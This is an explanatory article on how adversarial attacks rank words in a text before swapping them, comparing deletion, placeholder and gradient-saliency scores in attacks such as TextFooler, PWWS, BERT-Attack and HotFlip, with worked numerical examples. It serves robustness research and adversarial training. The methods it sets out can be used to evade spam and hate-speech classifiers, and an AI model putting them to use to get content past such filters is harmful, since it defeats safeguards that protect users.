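# Deletion-based word ranking and gradient saliency in attacks on text classifiers

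## Why must an attack on a text classifier choose which words to change?

A text classifier is a model that sorts texts into fixed categories, such as spam and legitimate mail, or positive and negative film reviews. An adversarial attack alters a text that the model labels correctly until the model gets it wrong, while a human reader would still give it the old label. Many of these attacks swap a few words for near-synonyms, so they need to find the words that most influence the target classifier, which is the model under attack. Two methods are common. Deletion-based ranking removes each word in turn, or replaces it with a placeholder, and records how much the classifier's output changes. Gradient saliency uses calculus to measure how steeply the classifier's error responds to small changes in the numbers that represent a word. Either method produces a word importance ranking, which orders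 the words of a text by their estimated influence, and the attack changes words in that order.

### From words to probabilities

A neural classifier computes with numbers, so text must first be converted into numbers. Hugging Face's *Behind the pipeline*, a tutorial for a widely used software library, follows two sentences through a small sentiment classifier. A tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and assigns each an integer. The name "HuggingFace", for example, becomes two tokens. The model's first layer turns each integer into an embedding, a vector that represents the token and often has 768 entries in smaller models. Later layers combine these vectors so that each one reflects its context, and a final layer converts the result into one raw score per label, called a logit.

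For "I hate this so much!" the logits are 4.17 for negative and −3.35 for positive. The softmax function divides the exponential of each logit by the sum of the exponentials, which gives probabilities of 0.9995 and 0.0005. The classifier outputs the label with the higher probability. The probabilities are useful to an attacker because they change before the label does. If a word swap lowered the negative probability from 0.9995 to 0.90, the label would stay the same, but the attacker would know that the swap had helped.

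### What counts as an adversarial text

Researchers first studied adversarial examples in image recognition, where an attacker can change many pixels by amounts too small to see. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) points out that this is impossible in text, because a reader can always tell two different strings of words apart. An altered text therefore has to meet some other condition, and the paper describes four kinds: it should keep the meaning, keep the grammar, stay close to the original character by character, or raise no suspicion in a reader. Which of these apply depends on the attacker. Someone trying to get an essay past a plagiarism checker needs good grammar, while someone sharing an illegal document may not mind if readers notice the changes.

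Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, give a typical example from their attack TextFooler. The target classifier was an LSTM, a network that processes a text word by word, and it correctly labelled this film review as negative: "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." TextFooler changed three of the twelve words, replacing "contrived situations" with "engineered circumstances" and "totally" with "fully", and the label flipped to positive. Sometimes changing one word is enough. Morris and colleagues changed "film" to "films" in the negative review "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd", which flipped the label to positive even though the classifier was BERT, a pretrained transformer network that was among the strongest text classifiers of its day.

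An attack repeatedly decides which position in the text to change and what to put there. Roth, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing*, divide attacks into a goal, a set of transformations, a search method and a set of constraints. The search method chooses the position. The transformations supply possible replacements, which might come from a thesaurus, nearby words in an embedding space, or a language model's predictions for a blanked-out word, and the constraints rule out unsuitable ones. TextFooler, for instance, collects up to 50 synonyms for a word, then drops any that have a different part of speech or would change the sentence's meaning too much.

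Choosing which words to change is separate from choosing their replacements, so a researcher can compare rankings by keeping the source of replacements fixed and changing only the method that picks positions. The approach of ranking words and then substituting them has lasted. *destroR* (2025), a study of attacks on Bangla-language classifiers, treats it as an established paradigm, and *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, 2026) compares its new attack with two older ones, BAE, which ranks words by deletion, and A2T, which ranks them by gradient.

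Researchers run these attacks mainly to find out how fragile a classifier is before an attacker does, and to support adversarial training. MIT News' *Hey Alexa! Sorry I fooled you* mentions spam filters and hate-speech detection as uses where fragility would matter. In adversarial training, developers add successful adversarial texts, with their correct labels, to the training data, hoping to make the model more robust. The attack's running time matters here because it must be run on many texts. In *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, Yoo and Qi (2021) by default generated enough adversarial texts to equal 20% of the training set before each round of adversarial training. For their 20,000 training reviews from the film site IMDB, that means 4,000 adversarial texts a round, and some search methods need to run the classifier tens of thousands of times to produce one.

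### Why the attacker cannot try everything

The search space of an attack is the set of all altered texts it may produce. Suppose a text has W words and each has T permitted substitutes. Every position then offers T + 1 options, the substitutes plus the original word, and the choices multiply across positions. Subtracting the one combination in which nothing changes gives the formula in Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*:

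(T + 1)^W − 1

Sentences in a standard set of film reviews average about 20 words. If each word has five possible substitutes, a 20-word sentence has 6^20 − 1, or about 3.7 quadrillion, altered versions. A classifier that processed a thousand texts a second would need roughly 116,000 years to process them all.

An attacker wants to change few words, but limiting the search to texts close to the original still leaves many candidates. If each word in a twenty-word sentence has five possible substitutes, there are 100 ways to change exactly one word, 4,750 ways to change two and 142,500 ways to change three.

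Greedy search avoids the explosion by fixing one word at a time. It tries every substitute at every position, keeps the single change that hurts the classifier most, and starts again from the altered text. Each round costs about W × T queries, a query being one run of the target classifier on one text, and there can be as many as W rounds. The total is therefore of order W²T. (If the attack may change each word only once, as in the experiments of Yoo and colleagues, later rounds have fewer positions left and the exact worst case is T × W(W + 1)/2.)

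Ranking the words removes the repeated sweep over positions. The attack sets the order once, at the start, then tries T substitutes at each position in turn, which takes on the order of WT queries. To build the ranking, deletion needs one extra query per word, or W in all, while a gradient needs one forward and one backward pass through the model regardless of the text's length. The table gives the worst case for five substitutes per word, at 20 words and at 150, roughly the length of an average Yelp review.

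| Search | Order of cost | 20 words | 150 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive | (T + 1)^W | 3.7 × 10^15 | 5 × 10^116 |
| Full greedy | W²T | 1,050 | 56,625 |
| Ranked by deletion, including the ranking | WT | 120 | 900 |

On a short sentence, an attacker could use either full greedy search or ranked search. Ranking is more useful on a long review, where full greedy search takes about sixty times as much computation. Neither method is guaranteed to find a successful attack. Greedy search can miss a pair of changes that work only together, and ranked search can miss more because it fixes the order of the words before testing any substitutions.

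### The ranked loop, line by line

Yoo and colleagues print the procedure as pseudocode. In words, it runs as follows.

1. Score every word of the original text for importance and sort the positions from highest to lowest.
2. Set the current text equal to the original.
3. Take the next position on the list.
4. Generate every permitted version of the current text that differs from it at that position only.
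5. Run the target classifier on each version and keep the one that gives the correct label the lowest probability.
6. If the classifier now gets the label wrong, stop and return that version. Otherwise make it the current text and go back to line 3.
7. If the list runs out, report failure.

Deletion and gradient saliency are used only in line 1, and the later lines are the same for both. Line 4 starts from the current text, so changes accumulate. If the ranking for the film review above had put "contrived" first, the loop might have replaced it with "engineered", found the label still negative, and moved to the second word on the list with "engineered" still in place. The loop does not update the ranking after a change, even though a word that mattered little in the original text may matter a good deal once its neighbour has changed.

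Line 5 uses the score 1 − F_y(x′), where x′ is the altered text and F_y(x′) is the probability that the classifier assigns to the correct label y. A score closer to 1 means the attack is closer to success.

Published versions of the loop differ in ways that can affect results. TextFooler skips stop words such as "the" and "when". It accepts only substitutes that lower the correct label's probability, whereas the pseudocode of Yoo and colleagues takes the best available version even when it is worse than the current text. When several substitutes flip the label, TextFooler picks the one that keeps the sentence closest in meaning to the original. When a word has no permitted substitute, TextFooler moves on to the next word, while the pseudocode as printed ends the search. The description accompanying the pseudocode, which is surely what the programmers intended, has the loop continue until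 it succeeds or has changed every word.

### Who can compute which ranking

A white-box attacker has the classifier's parameters and can compute gradients, while a black-box attacker sees only its outputs. *OASIS* (Chen, Xiao and Liang, 2026) further divides black-box attacks by whether the attacker sees the model's confidence scores or only the final label. Deletion-based ranking in its usual form needs the scores, because an attacker who sees only an unchanged label can't tell how close a deletion came to changing it. Gradient saliency needs white-box access. A white-box attacker can also delete words, so only that attacker can choose between the two methods.

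Jin and colleagues called selecting the important words trivial in the white-box case, because the attacker can inspect the gradients. They proposed deletion for attackers who can't. Their view treats the gradient as the true measure of a word's importance and deletion as a substitute, an assumption that later experiments could test.

### How researchers score an attack

The attack success rate is the share of attacked texts for which the attack finds an altered version that the classifier gets wrong. Chen and colleagues count only texts that the classifier originally labelled correctly, because a text it already gets wrong needs no attack. Some papers instead report after-attack accuracy, which is the classifier's accuracy after all successful alterations are made. Either measure can be calculated from the other if the original accuracy is known. Jin and colleagues cut an LSTM's accuracy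 on IMDB reviews from 89.8% to 0.3%, which is a success rate of 1 − 0.3/89.8, or 99.7%.

Researchers usually measure an attack's efficiency by its average number of queries per text, which Yoo and colleagues use as a stand-in for running time. Some experiments also limit the number of queries per text and count an attack as failed on that text if it runs out.

The share of words changed is the number of altered positions divided by the length of the text, so it is 3/12, or 25%, for the film review. An average over successful attacks only, such as the one Chen and colleagues use, can make a method that succeeds only on easy texts appear to change few words. Yoo and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing methods on texts that every method had attacked successfully.

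Similarity to the original is the hardest of the four to measure. The usual tool is a sentence encoder, a separate network that turns each text into a vector, and the similarity score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. *Evasion Attacks* (2026) lists meaning, fluency and label changes as things that any evaluation of robustness on text has to check. One TextFooler output that passed the automatic filters turned "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", and a classifier that calls the second version negative is arguably right. Morris and colleagues asked people to rate, on a scale from 1 to 5, whether TextFooler's changes preserved meaning. The average was 3.28, below their proposed minimum of 4 ("agree"). When they tightened the filters to match human judgement, the attack's success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%.

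An attack's success rate depends heavily on which texts the attack is allowed to produce, so two search methods are comparable only when they share a search space. For example, Jin and colleagues reported that TextFooler had a higher success rate than an earlier attack that used a genetic algorithm, but TextFooler had worked under looser constraints. When Morris and colleagues gave both attacks the same constraints, the genetic algorithm succeeded more often.

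## How does removing a word measure its importance?

Deletion-based ranking compares two runs of the target classifier, one on the full text and one on the text with a single word missing. Take the sentence "a dull but oddly moving film", and suppose a sentiment classifier gives it a probability of 0.90 of being positive, which is the correct label. (All the numbers for this sentence are invented.) Without "moving" the probability falls to 0.55, and without "dull" it rises to 0.97. With F_y again as the correct label's probability, and x∖i as the text without its i-th word, the importance of that word is

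I(i) = F_y(x) − F_y(x∖i)

This comes to 0.35 for "moving" and −0.07 for "dull".

An attacker needs to know the score's sign as well as its size. "Moving" supports the correct label and "dull" counts against it, so deleting "dull" makes the classifier more confident in the correct label. An attack that sorts the scores from highest to lowest therefore tries "dull" last. Suppose deleting "oddly" leaves a probability of 0.85, for a score of 0.05. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) notes that researchers who use the same score to explain a classifier commonly take its absolute value. Doing so here would rank "dull" ahead of "oddly". That ranking is useful for finding which words had any effect, but it would lead an attacker to prioritize a word whose removal works against the attack.

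The term F_y(x) is the same for every word, so it doesn't affect the order. In TextAttack, an open-source library of attacks, the code for *Greedy Word Swap with Word Importance Ranking* leaves this term out and sorts the words by the attack's score on each shortened text.

### Erasure before the attacks

The idea came from research on explaining neural networks. *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (Arras, Osman and colleagues, 2019) describes how computer vision researchers cover part of an image with a grey square and watch how the prediction changes. *Representation of linguistic form and function in recurrent neural networks* (Kádár, Chrupała and Alishahi, 2016) applies a similar method to sentences. Its omission score for "black" in "the black dog is running" is the distance between the network's vector for that sentence and its vector for "the dog is running". The score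 needs no label, so it measures how much a word matters to the representation as a whole, regardless of which way the word shifts a classification.

Later that year Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, tied the measurement to the correct label. They erased words, single entries of word vectors and hidden units, and recorded the relative change in the loss, L = −log F_y. For a word, the score is

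(L(x∖i) − L(x)) / L(x)

(The printed formula has the opposite sign, but the paper's tables and discussion follow this one.) "Moving" scores 4.67 and "dull" scores −0.71. Within one text, this score ranks words in the same order as the plain drop in probability, because the logarithm preserves order and every word has the same denominator. Between texts, the two measures can differ greatly. If the classifier is almost certain, L(x) is close to zero and the ratio can become enormous, while no score can fall below −1. That probably explains why "masterpiece" scored 104 with one of the paper's LSTMs, while the most negative word listed scored −0.90.

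Li and colleagues removed words to find out which ones confuse a model. One was "revelatory", in a review labeled negative: "flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams." Another was "bonehead" in "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer", which is praise. Attackers adapted the measurement to rank words in attacks on text classifiers.

### The scoring rules of published attacks

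Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*, introduced DeepWordBug, an attack that misspells important words, for example turning "Artist" into "Artsit". They started from a fact of calculus: for an input such as a pixel, the derivative predicts roughly how much a small change will move the output. A black-box attacker has no derivative, so they proposed making a change and measuring the effect directly. Trying every possible replacement would take too long, so they used one placeholder throughout, the "unknown" token that a word-based classifier substitutes for any word outside its vocabulary. They called the result the Replace-1 score:

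Replace-1(i) = F(x_1, …, x_i, …, x_n) − F(x_1, …, unknown, …, x_n)

This ranking suits DeepWordBug particularly well because a misspelled word is usually outside the vocabulary. A word-based classifier processes "Artsit" as "unknown", so the ranking measures almost exactly the change that the attack will make. It may not match the change made by an attack that uses synonyms.

Gao and colleagues also proposed two scores that use only part of the text. The temporal head score is the change in the prediction when the i-th word joins the words before it, and the temporal tail score is the change when it joins the words after it:

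Head(i) = F(x_1, …, x_i) − F(x_1, …, x_{i−1})

Tail(i) = F(x_i, …, x_n) − F(x_{i+1}, …, x_n)

For "favorite" in "This is definitely my favorite restaurant", the head score compares "This is definitely my favorite" with "This is definitely my". The tail score compares "favorite restaurant" with "restaurant". The head score suits recurrent networks such as LSTMs, which read from left to right and can produce a prediction after each word in a single pass. But an attacker who sees only final outputs would still have to submit every shortened text separately. Each score also ignores the words on one side of the target word. In the worked sentence, the head score for "dull" compares "a dull" with "a", which leaves out the later "but" that reverses the sentence's meaning. Gao and colleagues therefore also combined the two scores as Head(i) + λ × Tail(i), where λ is a weight that the attacker chooses.

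TextFooler, the attack by Jin and colleagues, deletes the word outright. If the label stays the same, the score is the plain drop F_y(x) − F_y(x∖i). If the deletion flips the label from y to some other label ȳ, the score also includes the new label's gain:

I(i) = [F_y(x) − F_y(x∖i)] + [F_ȳ(x∖i) − F_ȳ(x)]

With two classes, this extra term never changes the order of the words. The two probabilities add up to 1, so a deletion that lowers F_y raises F_ȳ by the same amount, and the term doubles the score of every word whose deletion flips the label. Those words already had the largest drops in F_y, because a deletion flips the label only if it takes F_y below 0.5.

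When there are three or more classes, adding the new label's gain in probability to the score of a word whose deletion changes the prediction can change the ranking. Suppose a news classifier gives probabilities of 0.60 for sport (the correct label), 0.30 for business and 0.10 for science. Deleting one word changes them to 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, so sport drops by 0.20 and remains the predicted label. Deleting another changes them to 0.42, 0.50 and 0.08. Sport drops by only 0.18, but the predicted label is now business, which has gained 0.20, so the second word scores 0.38 and ranks first.

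BERT-Attack, which Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *BERT-ATTACK*, built to fool BERT classifiers with substitutes suggested by BERT itself, uses logits instead of probabilities. It puts [MASK] in the word's place and takes the fall in the correct label's logit z_y:

I(i) = z_y(x) − z_y(x with [MASK] at position i)

The attack then considers replacing only a fixed percentage of the highest-ranked words, so it never replaces a word that ranks too low, however good its substitutes are.

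Newer attacks still use these rules, though they change much else. *Generating Valid and Natural Adversarial Examples with Large Language Models* (2023) ranks words by the drop in probability when the placeholder [UNK] replaces each one. Fazla, Krauter and colleagues (2025) use BERT-Attack's formula as their standard ranking in *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack*.

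### Probabilities, margins and single logits

A ranking can use either probabilities or logits, and Arras and colleagues define removal scores both ways. With two classes, the natural quantity to compare with the probability is the margin m, the correct label's logit minus the other label's. The softmax function then reduces to

F_y = 1 / (1 + e^(−m))

This function always rises as m rises, so ranking words by the probability left after deleting each one gives the same order as ranking them by the margin left. In the worked sentence, the margin is 2.20 for the full text, 0.20 without "moving" and 3.48 without "dull".

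With more classes, the margin is the gap between the correct label's logit and its strongest rival's, while the probability depends on all the rivals together:

F_y = 1 / (1 + Σ e^(−(z_y − z_k))), summed over every other label k

Suppose deleting word A leaves probabilities of 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05, with the correct label first, and deleting word B leaves 0.46, 0.27 and 0.27. Deleting B lowers the correct label's probability more. But the margin, the logarithm of the ratio of the top two probabilities, is 0.11 after deleting A and 0.53 after deleting B, so a ranking by margin, smallest first, puts A ahead. A is arguably the better choice for an attacker who will accept any wrong label, since deleting it brings the classifier closer to changing its prediction. The extra term in TextFooler's score accounts for this only when the deletion has already changed the predicted label.

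BERT-Attack's score leaves out the logits of the other classes, so it can rank words differently from the drop in probability even when there are only two classes. Suppose the logits for a text are 2.0 for positive and −0.2 for negative, which gives a positive probability of 0.90. Masking one word changes them to 1.2 and −1.0. Both fall by 0.8, so the probability stays at 0.90, but BERT-Attack gives the word a score of 0.8. Masking another word changes the logits to 1.7 and 1.5, which cuts the probability to 0.55, but that word scores only 0.3. How often such disagreements occur depends on the classifier, but with two classes, scoring words by the drop in the margin between the logits would prevent them.

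### An important word may be a poor one to replace

All these scores measure what happens when a word is deleted, but a synonym attack has to replace the word with another. Suppose the best substitute for "moving" is "touching", which is about as positive and lowers the probability only from 0.90 to 0.87. Replacing "oddly" with "weirdly" instead would lower it to 0.70, because this classifier associates "weirdly" with bad reviews. Deletion still ranks "moving" first, so the attack replaces it first and lowers the probability by only 0.03.

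The ranking can also be wrong about "dull". Deleting it helps the classifier, but replacing it with "tedious" might lower the probability to 0.80 if the classifier treats "tedious" as harsher. The negative score correctly measures the effect of removing "dull", but it puts a word that is useful to the attacker at the bottom of the list.

Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, addressed this with an attack called PWWS. For each word it computes S_i, the drop in the correct label's probability when the "unknown" token replaces the word. It also tries all the permitted substitutes and records ΔP*_i, the drop from the best one. It combines them as

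H_i = softmax(S)_i × ΔP*_i, where softmax(S)_i = e^(S_i) / Σ_k e^(S_k)

Yoo and colleagues summarise PWWS as multiplying the two drops, but this leaves out the softmax, which matters in the worked sentence. The table assumes that the placeholder gives the same scores as deletion and S is zero for "a", "but" and "film".

| Word | S | ΔP* | S × ΔP* | PWWS score H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| moving | 0.35 | 0.03 | 0.0105 | 0.0066 |
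| oddly | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.0100 | 0.0328 |
| dull | −0.07 | 0.10 | −0.0070 | 0.0146 |

The plain product keeps the deletion order of "moving", "oddly", "dull". With the softmax, the order becomes "oddly", "dull", "moving". Each S lies between −1 and 1, so the largest softmax weight can be at most e² (about 7.4) times the smallest. Here the ratio is only 1.5. The gains from substitution vary much more, so they largely decide the order. The softmax also keeps every weight positive. Without it, a word with a negative S would get a positive score if its best substitute also helped the classifier, because the product of two negatives is positive.

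Ren and colleagues give an example from a convolutional neural network (CNN) classifier. An attack that ordered words by S alone made 16 substitutions in a negative film review before the label flipped, including "sleep" to "quietus" and "nose" to "nozzle". PWWS, using the same source of substitutes, made only one, which put a 7 in the reviewer's score of "1/10". The review is hand-picked, and changing the score hardly preserves its meaning, but the example shows that changing the most influential word can be much less useful than changing another.

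PWWS has to try every substitute at every position before it makes its first change, which takes many more queries than deletion alone. It chooses each substitute by its effect on the original text. As Ren and colleagues describe the algorithm, it applies those choices in order without checking whether each is still the best after other words have changed.

### What removing one word at a time misses

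Reviewers often make the same point twice. If a review calls a film both "moving" and "touching", a classifier may stay confident when either word disappears, because the other is still there. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, illustrate the problem with a small network that behaves like this:

output = min(1, a + b)

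Suppose a classifier outputs min(1, a + b), where a is 1 if the first word is present and 0 if it is absent, and b is the same for the second word. With both words present, the output is min(1, 2) = 1. Removing either word alone leaves min(1, 1) = 1, so each word gets an importance of zero. Removing both lowers the output to 0, so the two words together account for the entire output.

The softmax can also shrink the deletion scores of important words, but this does less harm. Suppose two words each add 4 to the margin and nothing else contributes. The probability is 0.9997 with both words, 0.982 with one and 0.5 with neither, so each word's deletion score is only about 0.018, even though removing both lowers the probability by about 0.5. Both words still score higher than a word that adds 1 to the margin, so the ranking is preserved. In the min(1, a + b) case, the information is lost before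 the output is computed, so switching from probabilities to logits does not recover it.

The effect on an attack depends on how its loop replaces words. Suppose that replacing "moving" and "touching" together would flip the label, but replacing either alone changes nothing. TextFooler accepts only substitutes that help the attack, so it would reject each replacement in turn and fail. The loop of Yoo and colleagues takes the best available substitute even if it doesn't help, so it would replace one word, then the other, and succeed, provided that it reached both.

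The opposite error occurs when two words raise the output only if both are present. If the output is min(a, b), removing either word takes it from 1 to 0, so both get the maximum score. Once an attacker has neutralized one, changing the other gains nothing, but a ranking fixed at the start still places it near the top.

Testing groups of words avoids both errors, but there are many groups to test. A text of 20 words has 190 pairs, and one of 150 words has 11,175. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky looked for the smallest set of words whose removal changes the label. There were too many combinations to check, so they trained a second model by reinforcement learning to choose the words. The model received a reward of 1/|D| when removing a set D of |D| words changed the label. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* uses beam search, which masks one more word at each step and keeps several of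 the most promising sets. Keeping several sets makes it more likely that a word from a redundant pair is kept after the first step, when neither word stands out.

DeepWordBug's combined score partly fixes this problem with little computation. In the min(1, a + b) example, the head score is 1 for the first word and 0 for the second, and the tail score is the reverse, so with λ = 1 each word's combined score is 1. But with three redundant words, the middle one gets zero from both scores.

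Fazla and colleagues tried a more general method, LIME, which removes many different combinations of words and fits a linear model to the classifier's outputs. For the min(1, a + b) example, a linear fit to all four combinations would give each word a weight of 0.5. When the target was a transformer, LIME worked better than BERT-Attack's score on two of their five misinformation tasks. But it needed far more queries, even after they cut its samples from 5,000 to 500 per text.

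### Deleting a word or putting a placeholder there

Deleting "dull" from "a dull but oddly moving film" shifts the four words after it one place to the left. Replacing it with a placeholder, as in "a [MASK] but oddly moving film", leaves every other word in place. BERT adds a vector for each token's position to the token's embedding, so deleting a word also changes the input at every later position. The size of this side effect depends on where the word was, since deleting "moving" would shift only one word.

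Deleting a word also makes the words on either side of it neighbours. *An Attention Matrix for Every Decision* (2022) gives an example in which removing the word "is" raised the attention between two remaining tokens to 0.12, while replacing "is" with [UNK] raised it only to 0.08. (Attention is the weight that a transformer gives one token when it computes the vector for another.) The CNN that Jin and colleagues attacked has no position vectors, but it reads text through windows of three, four and five words, so deletion puts words that were previously too far apart into the same window.

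Replacing a word with a placeholder can also distort its score. BERT learned in pretraining to predict the word behind a [MASK], and *An Attention Matrix for Every Decision* argues that this makes importance scores too low. In "a dull but oddly [MASK] film", "dull but" already suggests that something favourable is coming, so the classifier may partly restore the missing word. The paper prefers [UNK] for that reason. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, used a different test and viewed [MASK] more favourably. They removed random tokens in five ways and measured how much accuracy BERT and RoBERTa, a retrained version of BERT, lost. Accuracy fell least with [MASK] and with an attention mask, which stops the model from attending to a token but leaves the other positions unchanged. With RoBERTa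 on film-review sentences, deletion lowered accuracy by up to 4.72 percentage points more than the attention mask did. A black-box attacker can't set an attention mask, though, because they can submit only text. None of these methods produces a text like those the classifier learned from, which complicates any use of the scores as explanations.

A placeholder keeps the other words in position only if it occupies as many tokens as the word it replaces. If BERT's tokenizer splits a rare word into three pieces and a single [MASK] takes its place, every later token moves two positions to the left. Later tokens can move to the right if the tokenizer doesn't recognise the placeholder and splits it up. A user on GitHub, where Jin and colleagues published TextFooler's code, noticed that the code replaces each word with the string "<oov>", for "out of vocabulary", although the paper describes deletion.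 The user thought that BERT would split the string into four tokens. A developer doubted this, and replied that they had tried both deletion and replacement and found no obvious difference.

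## What does a gradient say about a word, and what does it leave out?

Deletion measures a word's effect by changing the text and running the classifier again. A gradient predicts the effect of a change from the original text alone. The classifier represents the i-th word by an embedding e_i, and its loss, L = −log F_y, rises as the correct label's probability falls. The gradient of the loss with respect to e_i is a vector, g_i, with one entry for every number in the embedding. Each entry is the rate at which the loss changes when that number changes slightly and all the others stay fixed. If the embedding moves by a small vector d, then

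change in L ≈ g_i · d

The dot stands for multiplying matching entries and adding up the results.

For simplicity, suppose that "moving" in "a dull but oddly moving film" has an embedding of just two numbers, (0.8, −0.3), and a gradient of (−0.2, 0.1). Adding 0.01 to the first number of the embedding would lower the loss by about 0.002, and adding 0.01 to the second would raise it by about 0.001. One backward pass, the procedure that computes gradients during training, gives a gradient for every word in the text. To rank the words, an attack must reduce each gradient to a single number.

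### From choosing replacements to choosing positions

In an early attack on text, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) used gradients to choose replacement words. *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks* describes their attack on an LSTM that classified film reviews. They computed the gradient of the classifier's output with respect to each word's embedding and kept only the signs of its entries, which show whether each number in the embedding should go up or down to make the current label less likely. For a given position, they searched a 10,000-word dictionary for the word whose embedding differed from the current one in the directions that best matched this pattern. The LSTM had labelled all of its roughly 2,000 training reviews correctly, but changing an average of 9 words in reviews that averaged 71 made it mislabel every one.

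The attack had no rule about preserving meaning, so "I wouldn't rent this one" became "Excellent wouldn't rent this one". It also had no rule for choosing which word to replace. For that step, the pseudocode reads only "Select a word i".

Gradient saliency does the opposite. It uses the gradient to choose the position and leaves the replacement to a thesaurus or some other source. The score is the norm, or length, of the gradient vector:

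‖g_i‖ = √(g_i1² + g_i2² + … )

This is the L2 norm. The L1 norm adds up the absolute values of the entries, and the L∞ norm takes the largest absolute value. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021) lists all three as options, and Yoo and Qi chose L1 for their attack A2T. The choice can change the ranking. If one word's gradient is (3, 0) and another's is (2, 2), L1 ranks the second word higher, at 4 to 3, while L2 ranks the first word higher, at 3 to 2.83.

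According to *Jacobian Scopes* (2026), gradient saliency came from image recognition, where researchers took the gradient of a class score with respect to each pixel to see which regions mattered. A pixel is represented by one or a few numbers, but a word is represented by hundreds, so researchers had to decide how to combine the gradient entries for each word. Li, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, avoided the decision by drawing a heat map with a separate cell for the absolute value of every entry. An attack has to combine the entries because it needs one score per word.

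### Estimating a removal or a swap

Two other scores use the gradient's direction as well as its length. One is the dot product of the gradient and the embedding, g_i · e_i. Denil, Demiraj and de Freitas (2014), in *Extraction of Salient Sentences from Labelled Documents*, derived it from the way a network looks up embeddings. A one-hot vector has an entry for every word in the vocabulary, with a 1 for the chosen word and 0 for the others. Multiplying the embedding table by this vector gives the word's embedding, so the derivative of the loss with respect to that 1 is g_i · e_i.

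Lowering the 1 to 0 would replace the embedding with zeros, so the estimated effect of blanking out the word is

change in L ≈ −g_i · e_i

For "moving", g_i · e_i is −0.16 − 0.03 = −0.19, so the predicted rise in loss is 0.19. The sign matters because a predicted rise means that the word supports the correct label. Denil and colleagues nevertheless ranked words by the absolute value, reasoning that words with large derivatives need the least change to affect the score most.

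They used the scores to select sentences from film reviews, then tested the selection with a separate classifier. It was 82.84% accurate on the selected fifth of each review's sentences, compared with 73.20% on a random fifth and 83.04% on full reviews. This is good evidence that high-scoring sentences are informative, but the scores could still rank the words within a sentence poorly.

*Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (2018) explicitly uses the same dot product as a substitute for deletion that takes less computation. Setting a word's embedding to zeros leaves the later words in their places, so the estimate is closer to the effect of replacing the word with a placeholder than to that of deleting it. The reference point can also be a vector other than zero. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026), which estimates how much each token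 contributes to a reward model's score, multiplies the gradient by the difference between the token's embedding and that of a neutral token. An attacker could estimate the masking scores from the previous section in the same way, using [MASK] as the neutral token.

The other score comes from Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, an attack that mostly changes single characters. One of its examples turned "mood" into "mooP" in a news story, which changed the classifier's label from world news, at 57% confidence, to science and technology, at 95%. HotFlip estimates the effect of changing character a to character b as the derivative of the loss with respect to b's one-hot entry minus the derivative with respect to a's. Each of those derivatives is a dot product of the gradient and an embedding, as in the derivation by Denil and colleagues, so the estimate for a swap of words is

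change in L ≈ g_i · (e_new − e_old)

If "touching" has the embedding (0.7, −0.2), its difference from "moving" is (−0.1, 0.1). The dot product of this difference and the gradient, (−0.2, 0.1), gives a predicted rise in the loss of 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.03. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) use this calculation in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* to search for short phrases that cause errors when placed in front of almost any text.

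An attacker can use HotFlip's estimate to choose both the position and the replacement, by computing it for every permitted substitute at every position and ranking each position by its best substitute. PWWS also takes the best substitute into account, but it has to run the classifier on each candidate, while HotFlip needs only a dot product. This saves enough computation that *CamoDocs* (2026) still uses HotFlip's method to choose among a whole vocabulary of tokens.

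### What the norm discards

The norm's weaknesses are easiest to see in a linear classifier, because the slope is the same everywhere and the estimates are exact. Suppose the correct label's margin is the sum of contributions from two words, A and B, each the dot product of a fixed gradient and the word's embedding.

| Word | Gradient | Embedding | Norm of gradient | Gradient × embedding | Actual fall in margin if removed |
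|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 0) | (0, 2) | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| B | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 1.41 | 2 | 2 |

The norm ranks A first, but removing A changes nothing. Removing B lowers the margin from 2 to 0, which reduces the correct label's probability from 0.88 to 0.50. The L1 and L∞ norms also rank A first. Gradient times embedding gives the right answer for both words, so the mistake comes from taking the norm, not from the gradient.

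The reason is that the effect of a change depends on its direction. For a change d at an angle θ to the gradient,

g_i · d = ‖g_i‖ × ‖d‖ × cos θ

The norm is how much the margin falls when the embedding moves one unit in the most damaging direction, where cos θ is 1. Word A would be an excellent target if the attacker could move its embedding to (−1, 2), since the margin would fall by 3. But A's embedding is 0 in the first dimension, the only one that affects the classifier's output, so removing the word has no effect.

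The norm also has no sign. Reversing every entry of a gradient leaves its length unchanged, so the score doesn't show whether a word supports the correct label or counts against it. Madsen and colleagues raise this as a problem for explanations, where a reader would want to know which. It may matter less in an attack. Deletion put "dull" at the bottom of the list even though replacing it with "tedious" would have helped the attacker. The norm could rank "dull" highly, because it measures the classifier's sensitivity to a change at that position, whichever label the current word supports.

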